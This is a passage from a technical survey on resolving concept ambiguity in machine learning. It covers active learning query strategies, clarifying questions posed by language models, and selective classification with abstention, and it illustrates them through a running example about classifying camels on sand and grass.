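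Keeping the whole set of interpretations also protects against settling permanently on a worse one. In another of Dasgupta's examples, a learner keeps only its single best threshold and always requests a label for the case nearest to it. Its first few random labels miss a small group that makes up 5% of the data. The learner misclassifies that group but never requests a label from it, because the group is far from the threshold. Even with unlimited labels, it settles on a threshold with twice the error of the best one.

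These bounds all count errors on cases drawn from the same distribution as the questions. If that distribution contains no camels on grass and no cows on sand, the disagreement region has probability zero. The learner then meets any error target without asking any questions, and all four interpretations of "camel" remain possible.

### Questions that change a decision

Fully identifying the concept can also be unnecessary. Suppose a desert farm wants to use the camel learner, and all its animals stand on sand. Every interpretation labels the farm's camels "yes", so only its cows are in doubt. BALD would still query a camel on grass first, because that gives the most information about the concept as a whole.

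*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) showed that choosing cases this way can work poorly. A large collection of images or text from the web contains many obscure items, and BALD tends to pick them because the model is most uncertain about them. In one experiment, BALD's accuracy fell as the pool of cases grew, and it can do worse than random selection. The paper also gives a mathematical example where the information about the model grows without limit while the information about the predictions of interest shrinks to zero.

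Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much the answer y about a case x would reveal about the label y\* of a future case x\*, averaged over the future cases the learner expects:

EPIG(x) = E over x\* of I(y; y\* | x, x\*)

I is mutual information, which DivDis applies to pairs of heads. For the farm's cows, an answer about a camel on grass provides 0.12 bits and one about a cow on sand provides 0.97, so EPIG selects the cow. To calculate this, the designer needs examples of future cases but not their labels. Across a range of datasets, EPIG often led to better predictions than BALD, especially when the pool contained a lot of irrelevant material.

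Golovin and colleagues had already given a method, *equivalence class edge cutting*, for the case where the learner has a fixed set of decisions to make. It groups all interpretations that lead to the same decision and tries to find the right group. For the farm, A and C both exclude the cows, while B and D both include them. The method draws an edge between every two interpretations from different groups, with a weight equal to the product of their weights. An answer cuts an edge if it eliminates at least one of the interpretations the edge connects. The learner asks the question whose answer it expects to cut the most edge weight.

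The farm has four edges: A–B with weight 0.12, A–D with 0.04, B–C with 0.06 and C–D with 0.02. Asking about a cow on sand cuts all of them, a total weight of 0.24, whatever the answer. Asking about a camel on grass cuts 0.20 if the answer is "yes" and 0.18 if it is "no", an average of 0.19. The learner asks about the cow and stops after one answer, without knowing whether "camel" means the animal (A) or requires sand as well (C).

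The saving can be much larger. Suppose the only decision about the 1,000 named camels is whether a particular one, say the last, is the right one. Asking about that camel settles it in one question. Generalized binary search rates all the questions equally, so it may ask about the other camels first and need about 500 questions on average. Golovin and colleagues proved that the average number of questions edge cutting needs is at most 2 ln(1/w) + 1 times the lowest possible average, where w is again the smallest weight.

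They also considered a more obvious remedy, which is to choose questions by information gain about the groups. This can fail badly, because two questions may settle the matter together even though neither helps alone, and a rule that scores them one at a time will give both low scores. In tests with human subjects, a faster approximation of edge cutting usually did better than information gain and binary search at identifying which economic theory best described a person's financial choices. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) extends the approach to neural networks that choose questions in batches.

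This partly answers Soares's worry about a system that asks about wind patterns before it asks about brains, because a question that changes no decision scores zero. However, somebody has to list the decisions, and the list may leave out later ones. If the farm buys a meadow, for example, A and C will give different answers about camels that walk onto it.

### Do real models pick the useful cases?

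In all these calculations, the learner has explicit interpretations and a weight for each. An ordinary neural network doesn't, so the usual substitute is *uncertainty sampling*, in which the network queries a human about the cases where it is least confident. The simulation by Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues showed that this fails if the network is confidently wrong about the cases that matter.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found that having a network select which examples people label can work when the network has first trained on a large, general collection of data. In their version of Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds appeared on the matching background. The pretrained network selected mismatched birds for labeling far more often than chance would predict. Its average accuracy on balanced test images was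 11 percentage points higher than with random selection, and it matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth as many labels.

The reduction in labels was smaller on the other three datasets. Random selection needed 1.8 times as many labels for identifying species in wildlife camera photographs, 1.6 times as many for detecting people in scenes where they usually appeared near buildings instead of trees, and 1.3 times as many for predicting star ratings from product reviews. The advantage on Waterbirds grew as Tamkin and colleagues made mismatched birds rarer, which supports their view that the advantage came from resolving ambiguity.

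Networks without pretraining did no better, or did worse, when they chose their own questions. Taylor and colleagues had argued that a Bayesian classifier could detect ambiguity in the tank example if it had a variable for how much light levels matter, and that the hard part was having the right variables. Pretraining may supply those variables. Tamkin and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could read both the bird and the background from a network's internal features. Of the four possible combinations, it identified the right one 40% of the time with pretraining and 31% without, compared with 25% for guessing. They call the difference large, but it looks too small to explain the whole effect.

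Pretraining did not always help. On tumour images and satellite photographs, which look very unlike the images used in pretraining, uncertainty sampling did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) reports that a pretrained network made an existing selection method perform worse on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for most of the label budgets tested. A second network, without pretraining, then learned from the chosen images, so the result may only mean that images worth asking about for one network are poor choices for another. All these tests used models that are very small by today's standards. Tamkin and colleagues saw some benefit from pretraining on more images but none from using a deeper network, which is weak evidence about how much better current models would choose cases.

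### Reasoning shortcuts

Some newer work returns to interpretations that a computer can list. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which recognises things, with logical rules about them. It takes a *reasoning shortcut* when it satisfies every rule but attaches the wrong meanings to what it recognises. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four network outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, and the second and third as well. Eight assignments of the digits obey both rules, but only one is intended.

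Two questions are enough to find the correct assignment. If the person says that the first output means 0, the fourth must be 3, and only two of the eight assignments remain. Asking about the second output then identifies the correct one. One question is not enough, because it has only four possible answers and there are eight assignments. Takemura and colleagues prove that with r possible labels and m remaining assignments, a learner always needs at least log_r m questions, and never more than the number of outputs on which the assignments disagree.

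They also describe a greedy strategy that looks for the question and answer that would eliminate the most assignments. It has no worst-case guarantee because it scores a question by its most helpful answer, however unlikely. With the named camels, a "yes" to any photograph would eliminate 999 candidates, but the chance of a "yes" is one in a thousand. Generalized binary search takes that probability into account.

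They tested a related repair method on eight benchmark tasks. The method finds an assignment that obeys the rules but differs from the intended one, sets one of the differing outputs to its correct meaning, and repeats. Because it needs to know the intended assignment, the results show how many labels a person would have to supply, but not how well a learner would choose which ones to ask for. Four tasks with handwritten digits needed only one or two labels, while a task about driving decisions needed a label for each of its 21 outputs.

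The greedy repair succeeded on six tasks. A random version also succeeded at least some of the time on six, including one where the greedy version failed, so the greedy version had no clear advantage. Neither solved a second driving task within 100 rounds. This is puzzling, because each round of the greedy method as described fixes a new output, and there were only 21 to fix.

A learner can stop asking once no rival assignment remains. Takemura and colleagues proved that checking this is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every problem. Their program took about half a second at most, but when each label could serve for several outputs, it stopped at its limit of 10,000 assignments on four of the eight tasks.

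### When the pool lacks the right case

Most of these methods select from a pool of unlabelled cases that someone has already collected. Tamkin and colleagues write that a model "cannot elicit labels for examples that do not exist". If the camel learner's pool contains only camels on sand and cows on grass, every question scores zero, and the learner finishes with no sign that anything is unresolved. DivDis needed only a few labels to choose between its heads, but it also depends on what its unlabelled images contain.

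A bigger pool helps if the missing cases are merely rare. When one photograph in 1,000 shows a camel on grass, a random pool of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, and a pool of 3,000 has a 5% chance. Unlabelled photographs are easy to collect, so a bigger pool is often practical. But even a very large pool will not contain a kind of case that first occurs after the learner is in use.

The learner could invent the missing case, as Taylor and colleagues suggested for a tank on a sunny day. Dasgupta warned in 2004 that invented queries can look so unnatural that people cannot classify them. Image generators can now easily produce a convincing camel on grass, but realism does not help if the person has no settled answer. Before heart surgery existed, a learner might have asked doctors about an invented patient with a stopped heart and a good chance of recovery. Doctors had never had to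 judge such a case, so the learner could no longer have assumed that their answer was correct.

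## Asking with comparisons, counterexamples and words

So far the learner has asked only for labels, each a yes or no about a single case. A person can also compare cases, look for a mistake, point to part of a photograph or explain what they meant. The table shows how much information the camel learner can expect from each kind of question, out of the 1.85 bits it needs. The figures assume that the person answers correctly, or picks at random when a forced choice offers no right answer.

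| Question | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Is this camel on grass a "camel"? | 1.00 bit |
| Which is the "camel", the camel on grass or the cow on sand? | 0.69 bits |
| The same choice, with "both" and "neither" allowed | 1.85 bits |
| Is either of these two a "camel"? | 0.72 bits |
| Which part of this camel on sand makes it a "camel"? | 1.57 bits |
| Do you mean the animal, the background, both together or either one? | 1.85 bits |

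### Comparing cases

The learner can take the photograph that scores highest under each of two rival interpretations and ask the person which one is the camel. The CoinRun agent asked this kind of question about its two candidate rewards. The question works well if the person meant the animal (A) or the background (B). Someone who meant a camel in a desert (C) would reject both photographs, and someone who meant either feature (D) would accept both, but the question forces them to pick one. If the person picks the camel on grass, the learner can rule out only B.

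A forced choice shows which case fits the concept better, but even that case may not fit. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the choice with a label. In its interface, a person might pick "bad" as the most positive word in a list and then mark it as negative.

They study two such questions. In one, the person picks the best or worst example from a list and labels it. In the other, the person ranks the whole list and marks the last item that belongs to the concept. To learn from these answers, the learner needs a *response model*, which gives the probability of each answer under each interpretation. Here every case is a list of numbers x and every interpretation a list of weights θ. The score x·θ is higher the more clearly the case belongs. The probability that the person picks case i as the best example is:

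P(i) = exp(k xᵢ·θ) / Σⱼ exp(k xⱼ·θ)

The constant k is larger for people who choose more consistently. With k = 2, a person picks the better of two cases 88% of the time if their scores differ by one, and either case equally often if the scores are equal. The model treats a ranking as a series of picks, each from the cases not yet ranked.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tried this on the task of learning which words have positive connotations. The last column below follows from the other two.

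| Question | Number needed for 75% accuracy | Seconds per question | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark the cut-off | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%, and picking one word was slightly faster overall. Choosing the question type and list length by the information they gave per second saved the learner more than 57% of the time. Real people supplied the response times, but the researchers simulated the answers from earlier ratings of each word. The savings therefore depend on people picking and ranking about as consistently as the simulated answers did.

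Ranking all four kinds of photograph and marking a cut-off would settle what "camel" means, but the cut-off alone is enough, so sorting the photographs into two piles would work just as well. The order might even mislead the learner. Someone who meant the animal could still rank the camel on sand above the camel on grass because it looks more typical, and under the response model, this would count as evidence that sand matters.

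*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (Huang, Yang and Fu, 2026) adds two questions about groups of cases, "are all of these X?" and "is any of these X?" A "yes" to the first or a "no" to the second labels the whole group, while the opposite answers give only partial information. The learner finds the best cases to ask about with each type of question, then picks a type at random, favouring those with more expected information.

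The camel learner learns less from a group question than from a single label. Group questions help much more with finding the one named camel among 1,000, which took about 500 labels on average. By asking whether the camel is in a given half of the remaining photographs, the learner can find it in ten questions. But the person may have to look through 500 photographs to give the first answer, so the learner only gains if judging a group takes much less work than judging its members one by one. This is true of the pooled medical tests that Huang and colleagues use as an example, where a laboratory tests a mixture of several patients' samples.

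### Asking for a counterexample

In all these questions the learner chooses the cases, but in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) the person does. The learner presents all its remaining interpretations (its version space), and the person looks for a case that all of them get wrong or reports that there is none. The paper calls the person a *search oracle*, where an oracle is any source that answers the learner's questions.

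A person's search for mistakes can reveal that the intended interpretation is missing from the learner's set. Suppose the person meant only living camels. The learner would never request a label for the bronze camel on sand, but a person looking for mistakes might bring it up, and its label would contradict all four interpretations.

The learner then needs new interpretations, so Beygelzimer and colleagues give it a series of increasingly large sets of rules. It starts with the smallest set and asks the person for a counterexample. If the person finds one, the set was too simple, and the learner moves to the smallest set containing a rule that fits every label so far. It then requests labels in the disagreement region as usual and asks for another counterexample. It stops when the person finds none and the remaining rules disagree on few enough cases.

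This can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed. If the person supplies one example of an "adolescent camel", the number of labels needed for an error of at most ε falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε), because the learner only has to find each end of the age range by repeated halving. For an error of 0.1%, it needs roughly 20 labels instead of 1,000.

The guarantee requires that some set in the series contain a rule that makes no errors, although Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a version for noisy labels. The exponential saving also requires that the rules left after the counterexamples have a small disagreement coefficient, so that the learner needs few further labels. There is no such saving for calves, because the learner can already find the cut-off from labels alone by repeatedly halving the range.

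A counterexample to a single rule can be much less useful. If the learner's rule is that adolescent camels are three to five years old, the person may offer an adolescent one day short of three, which moves the boundary by only a day. This is why the search oracle has to find a case that every remaining rule misclassifies.

Searching for counterexamples usually takes more effort than labelling, though it can be quick for someone building a hate speech filter, since the web has plenty of examples. However, the theory assumes that an unsuccessful search proves no counterexample exists. A person who has never thought about bronze camels will report none, and nobody can search for a kind of case that does not exist yet.

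### Pointing to the feature that matters

The learner could also show a photograph it has already seen, a camel on sand, and ask which part makes it a camel. Pointing to the animal means A, and pointing to the sand means B. This works even if the learner's pool contains only camels on sand and cows on grass. If the person points to both, they could mean that a camel needs both features (C) or that either is enough (D), and the learner needs a label to find out.

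Pointing to part of a photograph shows where a feature is, but not which feature is meant. The animal's outline, its colour and the fact that it is alive all belong to the same part of the photograph. People may also not know which feature matters. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues note that experts who make complex judgements well often struggle to explain which features they used, and that this is largely why learning systems ask them only for labels. Lee and colleagues suggest showing people which parts of an image each head relies on, which is easier for people because they only have to recognise the right feature.

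### Asking in words

The question "Do you mean the animal or the background?" covers every photograph at once, but it leaves out interpretations C and D. A person who meant one of those might reply "both", which could mean C or D. The longer question in the table avoids this ambiguity by offering all four interpretations.

To ask such a question, the learner must put its interpretations into words. The heads that DivDis trains have no names, and a head that someone describes as "the animal" may respond to brown legs. The person must also understand the words as the learner does. Someone who meant only living camels would answer "the animal", and the learner would still classify the bronze statue as a camel. Asking the person to label a photograph of the statue would have exposed the difference. It therefore makes sense to use words to narrow the interpretations, then check the result on a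 few concrete cases.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can draft these questions. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have the model do this in four steps:

1. It generates possible solutions that fit everything the person has said.
2. It generates several candidate questions.
3. It works out what the answer to each question would be under each solution.
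4. It asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.

Suppose a model lists 20 possible meanings of "camel". If ten of them include a camel on grass, asking whether one counts as a camel gives one bit of information. If only two exclude statues, asking about a statue gives an expected 0.47 bits. If none of the listed meanings excludes statues, the question gives no expected information and the model will not ask it. The drafting method therefore depends on realizability as much as the earlier methods do.

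Kobalczyk and colleagues tested their method on the game of 20 Questions, in which a player guesses an animal from yes-or-no answers. A model that chose among five questions by checking them against 20 sampled animals guessed better than one that simply wrote a question. The model that checked its questions did worse when it weighted the animals by its own probabilities than when it weighted them equally. The advantage of the four-step method was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

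A question that lists every solution would give the most information, but the person would have to examine them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore prefer questions with few possible answers. In their tests, a second model or a computer program answered the questions, so the tests did not show whether people would understand them.

### Generative active task elicitation

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested model-written questions on people. In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method they first released in 2023, a language model interviews a person about a task and then uses the conversation to predict how that person would judge new cases. They used GPT-4 and instructed it to generate the most informative question it could, but it did not calculate information gain.

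The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three tasks: explaining which news articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some judged cases that GPT-4 had invented, some answered its yes-or-no questions, and some answered its open-ended questions. Others wrote a description of their preferences or, for the news task only, labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged a set of test cases. Li and colleagues measured how much, and how quickly, the earlier responses raised the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's judgements of the test cases.

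Open-ended questions did significantly better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the ethics of stealing bread. For articles, they also did better than labelling existing cases. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description. The experiment had only 19 to 31 people for each combination of method and task, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

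For email addresses, predictions seemed slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information, although this may have been chance. The preprint *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes a participant who wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People's stated rules can differ from the ones they apply, so a learner that accepts the stated rule may discard the right interpretation.

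Invented cases cause other difficulties. One participant accepted an address that GPT-4 had made up but found its placeholder ending, "example.com", "a bit weird". Another, asked about stealing bread from a large corporation, said it was probably fine if done to feed a family but not if done to get back at the corporation. Participants could reply in their own words, so GPT-4 received a distinction that a yes or no would have left out.

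Generated images can be meaningless to the person, as Dasgupta warned. For example, a learner might generate an animal halfway between a camel and a cow because its interpretations disagree about it. If each interpretation gives a confident answer, the question appears to provide a full bit of information, but the person may have no word for what they see. The learner can avoid such questions only if its response model allows for people being unsure.

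### How good are model-written questions?

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, compared language models with 42 people in a version of the game Battleship. Players could ask yes-or-no questions about the hidden ships before firing. The researchers translated each question into a short program and ran it on many possible boards to estimate the question's information gain. Llama-4-Scout asked questions that could not have revealed anything new 18.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. When these models drafted up to ten questions at a time and asked the one with the highest expected gain, these rates fell to 0.2% and 1.2%. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions even without this step.

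Better questions alone raised the two weaker models' targeting scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models improved much more when a separate calculation worked out what the answers implied about the ships. Similarly, a learner in the camel example could ask the right question about a camel on grass and then fail to use the answer to rule out B and C.

GPT-5 already asked good questions in Battleship, and today's models are stronger, so redundant questions are probably no longer the main problem. But Battleship has a known set of possible boards and no dispute about what counts as a ship, whereas a model asking someone what they mean by "camel" has to come up with the possible meanings itself.

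In a block-building task, *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that human builders often acted and then asked "like that?", which none of the tested models did. This is an easy way to invite a counterexample, because the person only has to look at the result and object. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

Even a good clarifying question can have a bad side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions, which GPT-5 had written and the researchers had selected for quality. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the person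 could install themselves, as they wanted, but that took two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, while the other group spent 81. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% compared with 61%), so answering questions seems to have made them less critical in general.

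People who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of the recommendations that were wrong about a topic it had asked about, and 43% of those that were wrong about something else. If the same holds for concepts, someone who has just told the learner that "camel" means the animal may be especially likely to overlook the bronze camel.

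## Giving no answer when the interpretations disagree

There may be no human to query when the camel learner encounters its first cow on sand. It can still avoid a mistake by abstaining, but a learner that abstains too often is useless, so it needs a rule for choosing which cases to leave unanswered.

A learner with such a rule is a selective classifier. It has a classifier f, which produces an answer for every case, and a selection function g, which equals 1 when the learner gives that answer and 0 when it abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, judge the pair by two numbers:

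coverage = E[g(x)]

risk = E[loss(x) · g(x)] / coverage

E is the average over cases, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is therefore the share of cases the learner answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases.

### Chow's rule

The oldest abstention rule comes from C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c. If the learner gives its most probable answer, its expected loss is the probability that the answer is wrong. It should therefore abstain when the highest class probability is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when it is at least 80% sure.

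A designer may prefer to set a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage instead of a penalty for not answering. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on the expected loss from answering.

The rule works well when classes overlap. Suppose two breeds of camel differ in average height by three standard deviations, and height is all the learner can observe. The best possible classifier gets 6.7% of animals wrong if it must answer every time. If it abstains within one standard deviation of the midpoint, it answers for 70% of the animals and gets 0.9% of those wrong. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) studies how few abstentions a learner needs to reach an error rate that no classifier could reach if it answered every time. For two bell-shaped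 groups, the necessary share of abstentions tends to zero as the target error rate falls, provided the groups have more than half the separation that the target would require without abstentions.

Concept ambiguity is a different problem because the uncertainty is about which rule the teacher has in mind, and a single model of one rule cannot represent that. A network that has learned to classify by background may give a cow on sand a 99% chance of being a "camel", so with c = 0.2 it answers, and it will do the same for other cows on sand. Better probabilities from a single model would not help. The teacher's labels are not random, so the true probability of "camel" is 0 or 1 for every photograph, and Chow's rule would never abstain if it used the true probabilities.

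A learner that keeps all four interpretations can apply Chow's rule to their combined weights. The most probable answer has a weight of 0.5 for a camel on grass and 0.6 for a cow on sand, so with c = 0.2 the learner abstains on both. With c = 0.45 it answers "no" for the cow on sand, with an estimated 40% risk of error. That estimate depends entirely on the prior weights, which the training labels did not test.

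### The unanimity rule

The learner can ignore the weights and answer only when every interpretation in the version space gives the same answer. It then answers "yes" for a camel on sand and "no" for a cow on grass, and abstains for a camel on grass or a cow on sand.

El-Yaniv and Wiener use the term *perfect selective classification* for a learner that is guaranteed to make no mistakes on the cases it answers. The unanimity rule achieves this under realizability because the intended interpretation fits all the labels and is therefore in the version space. If every interpretation in the version space gives the same answer, that answer is correct. The guarantee does not depend on the distribution of cases, so it still holds after a distribution shift.

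El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other rule with this guarantee can answer more cases. Suppose another rule is given the same two kinds of photograph and answers "yes" to a camel on grass. If the teacher had meant the background (B) or both features together (C), the labels would have been the same, so the rule would still have answered "yes" and been wrong. The same argument applies to any case in the disagreement region. They point out that putting a cut-off on a confidence score, as most practical systems do, does not produce this best selection function.

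### Two models in place of infinitely many

A learner can easily check four interpretations, but most learners have infinitely many. For concepts that a straight line separates, El-Yaniv and Wiener use two tests instead. The learner adds the new case to its training examples with the label "yes" and sees whether a line can still separate the classes, then does the same with "no". If a line can separate them both times, two interpretations that fit the training examples disagree about the new case, so the learner abstains.

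*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) presents a method that takes even less computation, for a program that translates English questions into database queries. Each word contributes some terms to the query, but the training examples show only whole questions and whole queries. Suppose the examples include translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". The program can translate "area of Ohio" by taking the terms for "cities in Ohio", subtracting those for "cities in Iowa" and adding those for "area of Iowa", even if the examples don't determine what each word contributes.

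An interpretation is a table M that records how often each word produces each term. M must satisfy SM = T on the examples, where each row of S counts the words in a question and the same row of T counts the terms in its translation. If the entries can be fractions, infinitely many tables may satisfy this equation. The program picks one table from the interior of the set of solutions and a second at random from a small ball around the first. If these two tables give the same translation of a new question, then with probability 1 every table in the set gives that translation.

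To see why, we can picture the tables as points on a sheet of paper. If the tables disagree about some part of a translation, those that agree with the first table on that part lie on a line through it. A second table chosen at random has no chance of being on that line, so it will disagree with the first. Allowing fractions adds some absurd tables to the set, but extra candidates can only cause more abstentions, not errors.

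Two interpretations can also replace all four in the camel example, if they are the right two. The animal (A) and the background (B) work because they disagree on both mixed combinations. The animal (A) and "either feature" (D) agree about a camel on grass, so a learner with only those two would answer instead of abstaining. A random choice works for Khani and colleagues because an average of two consistent tables is also consistent, and because the translation depends linearly on the table. Neural networks have neither property, and two networks trained in the usual way tend to learn the same shortcut.

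Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every answer the program gave was correct. It found the right terms for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%. The best conventional system of the time scored 91.1%, so the method gave up about a third of the correct answers to avoid errors, although the conventional system also relied on more hand-designed features.

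The perfect score is impressive because the method's assumptions were false for these questions. "Largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city, so the researchers used pairs of words instead of single words. They also removed training examples that did not fit the equations. Still, about 165 complete queries without an error are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%. In a separate test on artificial data that met the assumptions, they chose training examples that would mislead a conventional learner. That learner made mistakes that no confidence cut-off could fully remove. The unanimity rule made none, and the misleading examples could only make it abstain more often.

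### The link to active learning

The unanimity rule abstains on exactly the disagreement region, and no case outside it is worth asking about. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, turned this observation into a general method for building an active learner from a selective classifier. The learner requests a label whenever the classifier abstains, then retrains. With the unanimity rule, this is the method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner from two decades earlier. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv later extended the link between coverage and the number of labels needed to problems where no interpretation is perfect.

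After n random camels, the learner that classifies calves by age is in doubt about a new one only if its age falls between those of the oldest known calf and the youngest camel known not to be a calf. Each of the n + 1 camels is equally likely to be the new one, and only the oldest calf and the youngest non-calf among them could have been in doubt, so the chance of doubt is at most 2/(n + 1). Adding this up over a million camels gives about 28 requests, compared with 20 for a learner that can choose any camel in the herd to ask about.

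Khani and colleagues used the same idea to choose training questions. Their program requested a translation only if it could not already work one out by adding and subtracting earlier examples. It needed half as many translations as random selection to get the same number of correct answers.

### The price in coverage

A learner that abstains on everything is also never wrong, so a guarantee of no errors is worth little without a guarantee of coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved one for a finite set of interpretations. If the learner has m random labelled examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

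coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) [ (ln 2) · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ) ]

|F| is the number of interpretations before any labels, and |X| is the number of kinds of case. To prove this, take any group of interpretations that disagree on more than a share ε of cases. The chance that m random examples all miss those cases, which would leave the whole group in the version space, is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2 to the power |F| such groups, so multiplying the two numbers limits the chance that any group survives, and setting the product equal to δ gives the bound. The version with |X| counts sets of cases instead of sets of interpretations.

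The camel learner starts with 16 possible rules for four kinds of photograph. After training on 100 random photographs, it has a 95% chance of reaching at least 94% coverage, provided that the photographs it sees in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. If training includes only the two familiar combinations and half the photographs in use are mixed, coverage falls to 50%, though the learner still makes no errors.

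When the concept is the name of one camel among 1,000, the bound guarantees 90% coverage after about 7,000 random labels. A learner that always answers needs about 100 to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%. Certainty takes more labels because the number needed grows with the number of interpretations instead of its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener used concepts of this type to show that nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

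With infinitely many interpretations, coverage may be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe cases that lie on two facing arcs, with a straight line separating the classes. However many labels the learner has, for any new point on either arc, some line that fits those labels separates the point from the labelled points in its class, so the learner always abstains. But they also proved that if the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, coverage for linear concepts approaches 100% as labels accumulate.

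### The star number

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) introduced the *star number*, which separates the concepts with a coverage guarantee from those without one. It is the largest s for which there are a central interpretation and s cases such that, for each case, another interpretation differs from the central one on that case but not on the other s − 1. Each case then needs its own label, because labels for the others cannot rule out the interpretation that differs there.

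| Concept | Star number |
|---|---|
| "Calf", meaning any camel below some age | 2 |
| The name of one camel among 1,000 | 999 |
| An age range that covers at least a tenth of the scale | 20 to 22 |
| An age range of any width | infinite |

*Localization of VC Classes* (2016) shows that, under realizability, the expected share of cases in the disagreement region after n random examples is at most of order s/n for any distribution, where s is the star number. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives a similar bound that holds with high probability. If the star number is infinite, no such bound holds for all distributions, and in the worst case an active learner also loses its exponential reduction in the labels it needs. The disagreement coefficient also separates finite from infinite star numbers, because its largest value over all distributions equals the star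 number.

Straight lines in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number, so most practical concepts have no guarantee that covers every distribution. Assuming a minimum size for the concept may help, as it does for the age ranges in the table. An arbitrarily narrow range could fall between any two camels the learner has seen, so the learner can never safely answer "no". Knowing that the range covers at least a tenth of the scale rules this out and lowers the star number to about 20.

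### Abstaining when someone chooses the cases

An adversary could send a learner cases it is likely to get wrong. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of random cases into which an adversary can insert any others. The learner is told the correct label after each case and is not penalized for abstaining on the inserted ones. The unanimity rule never makes a mistake in this setting, but it may abstain on a large share of the random cases if the star number is infinite.

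For concepts made up of several age ranges, Goel and colleagues suggest a riskier rule. If the nearest known cases on either side of a new case have the same label, the learner gives the new case that label. Otherwise it abstains. The label can be wrong, but each mistake reveals a range or gap the learner did not know about, so it makes at most two mistakes per range, however many cases the adversary inserts.

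Their general method follows the same reasoning. For each new case, the learner calculates how flexible its set of remaining interpretations would be after a "yes" and after a "no". Flexibility is the probability that those interpretations could label a handful of random cases in every possible way. If both answers would leave at least 60% of the present flexibility, the learner abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that leaves more, so a mistake removes at least 40% of the flexibility. For a single age range, it abstains on at most 12 ordinary cases on average, however long the stream. The number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

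The method needs to know the distribution of ordinary cases. Without that knowledge, Goel and colleagues have guarantees only for a few simple families of concepts. The method can also make a limited number of mistakes, so it is unsuitable where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

### Tests on real data

Often no candidate fits every training example, so the version space is empty. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv describe a version of unanimity for this case, in which the learner keeps every candidate whose training error is close to the lowest and answers only when they all agree. With high probability, each answer matches the best candidate's, though that candidate may be wrong.

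To check a single case, the learner can retrain while forcing the opposite answer on that case. If the training error hardly rises, another interpretation fits the data almost as well, and the learner should abstain. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, approximated this test with support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible gap. Their method consistently did better than abstaining on the cases nearest the boundary.

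Retraining a large network for every photograph is rarely practical, so most tests under distribution shift use a quick score instead. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) compared nine scores on nine types of classifier and 32 tasks. In each task, the classifier trained on several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, then had to classify a kind it had not seen, such as cartoons. They set the cut-off so that the classifier would answer for 95% of familiar images.

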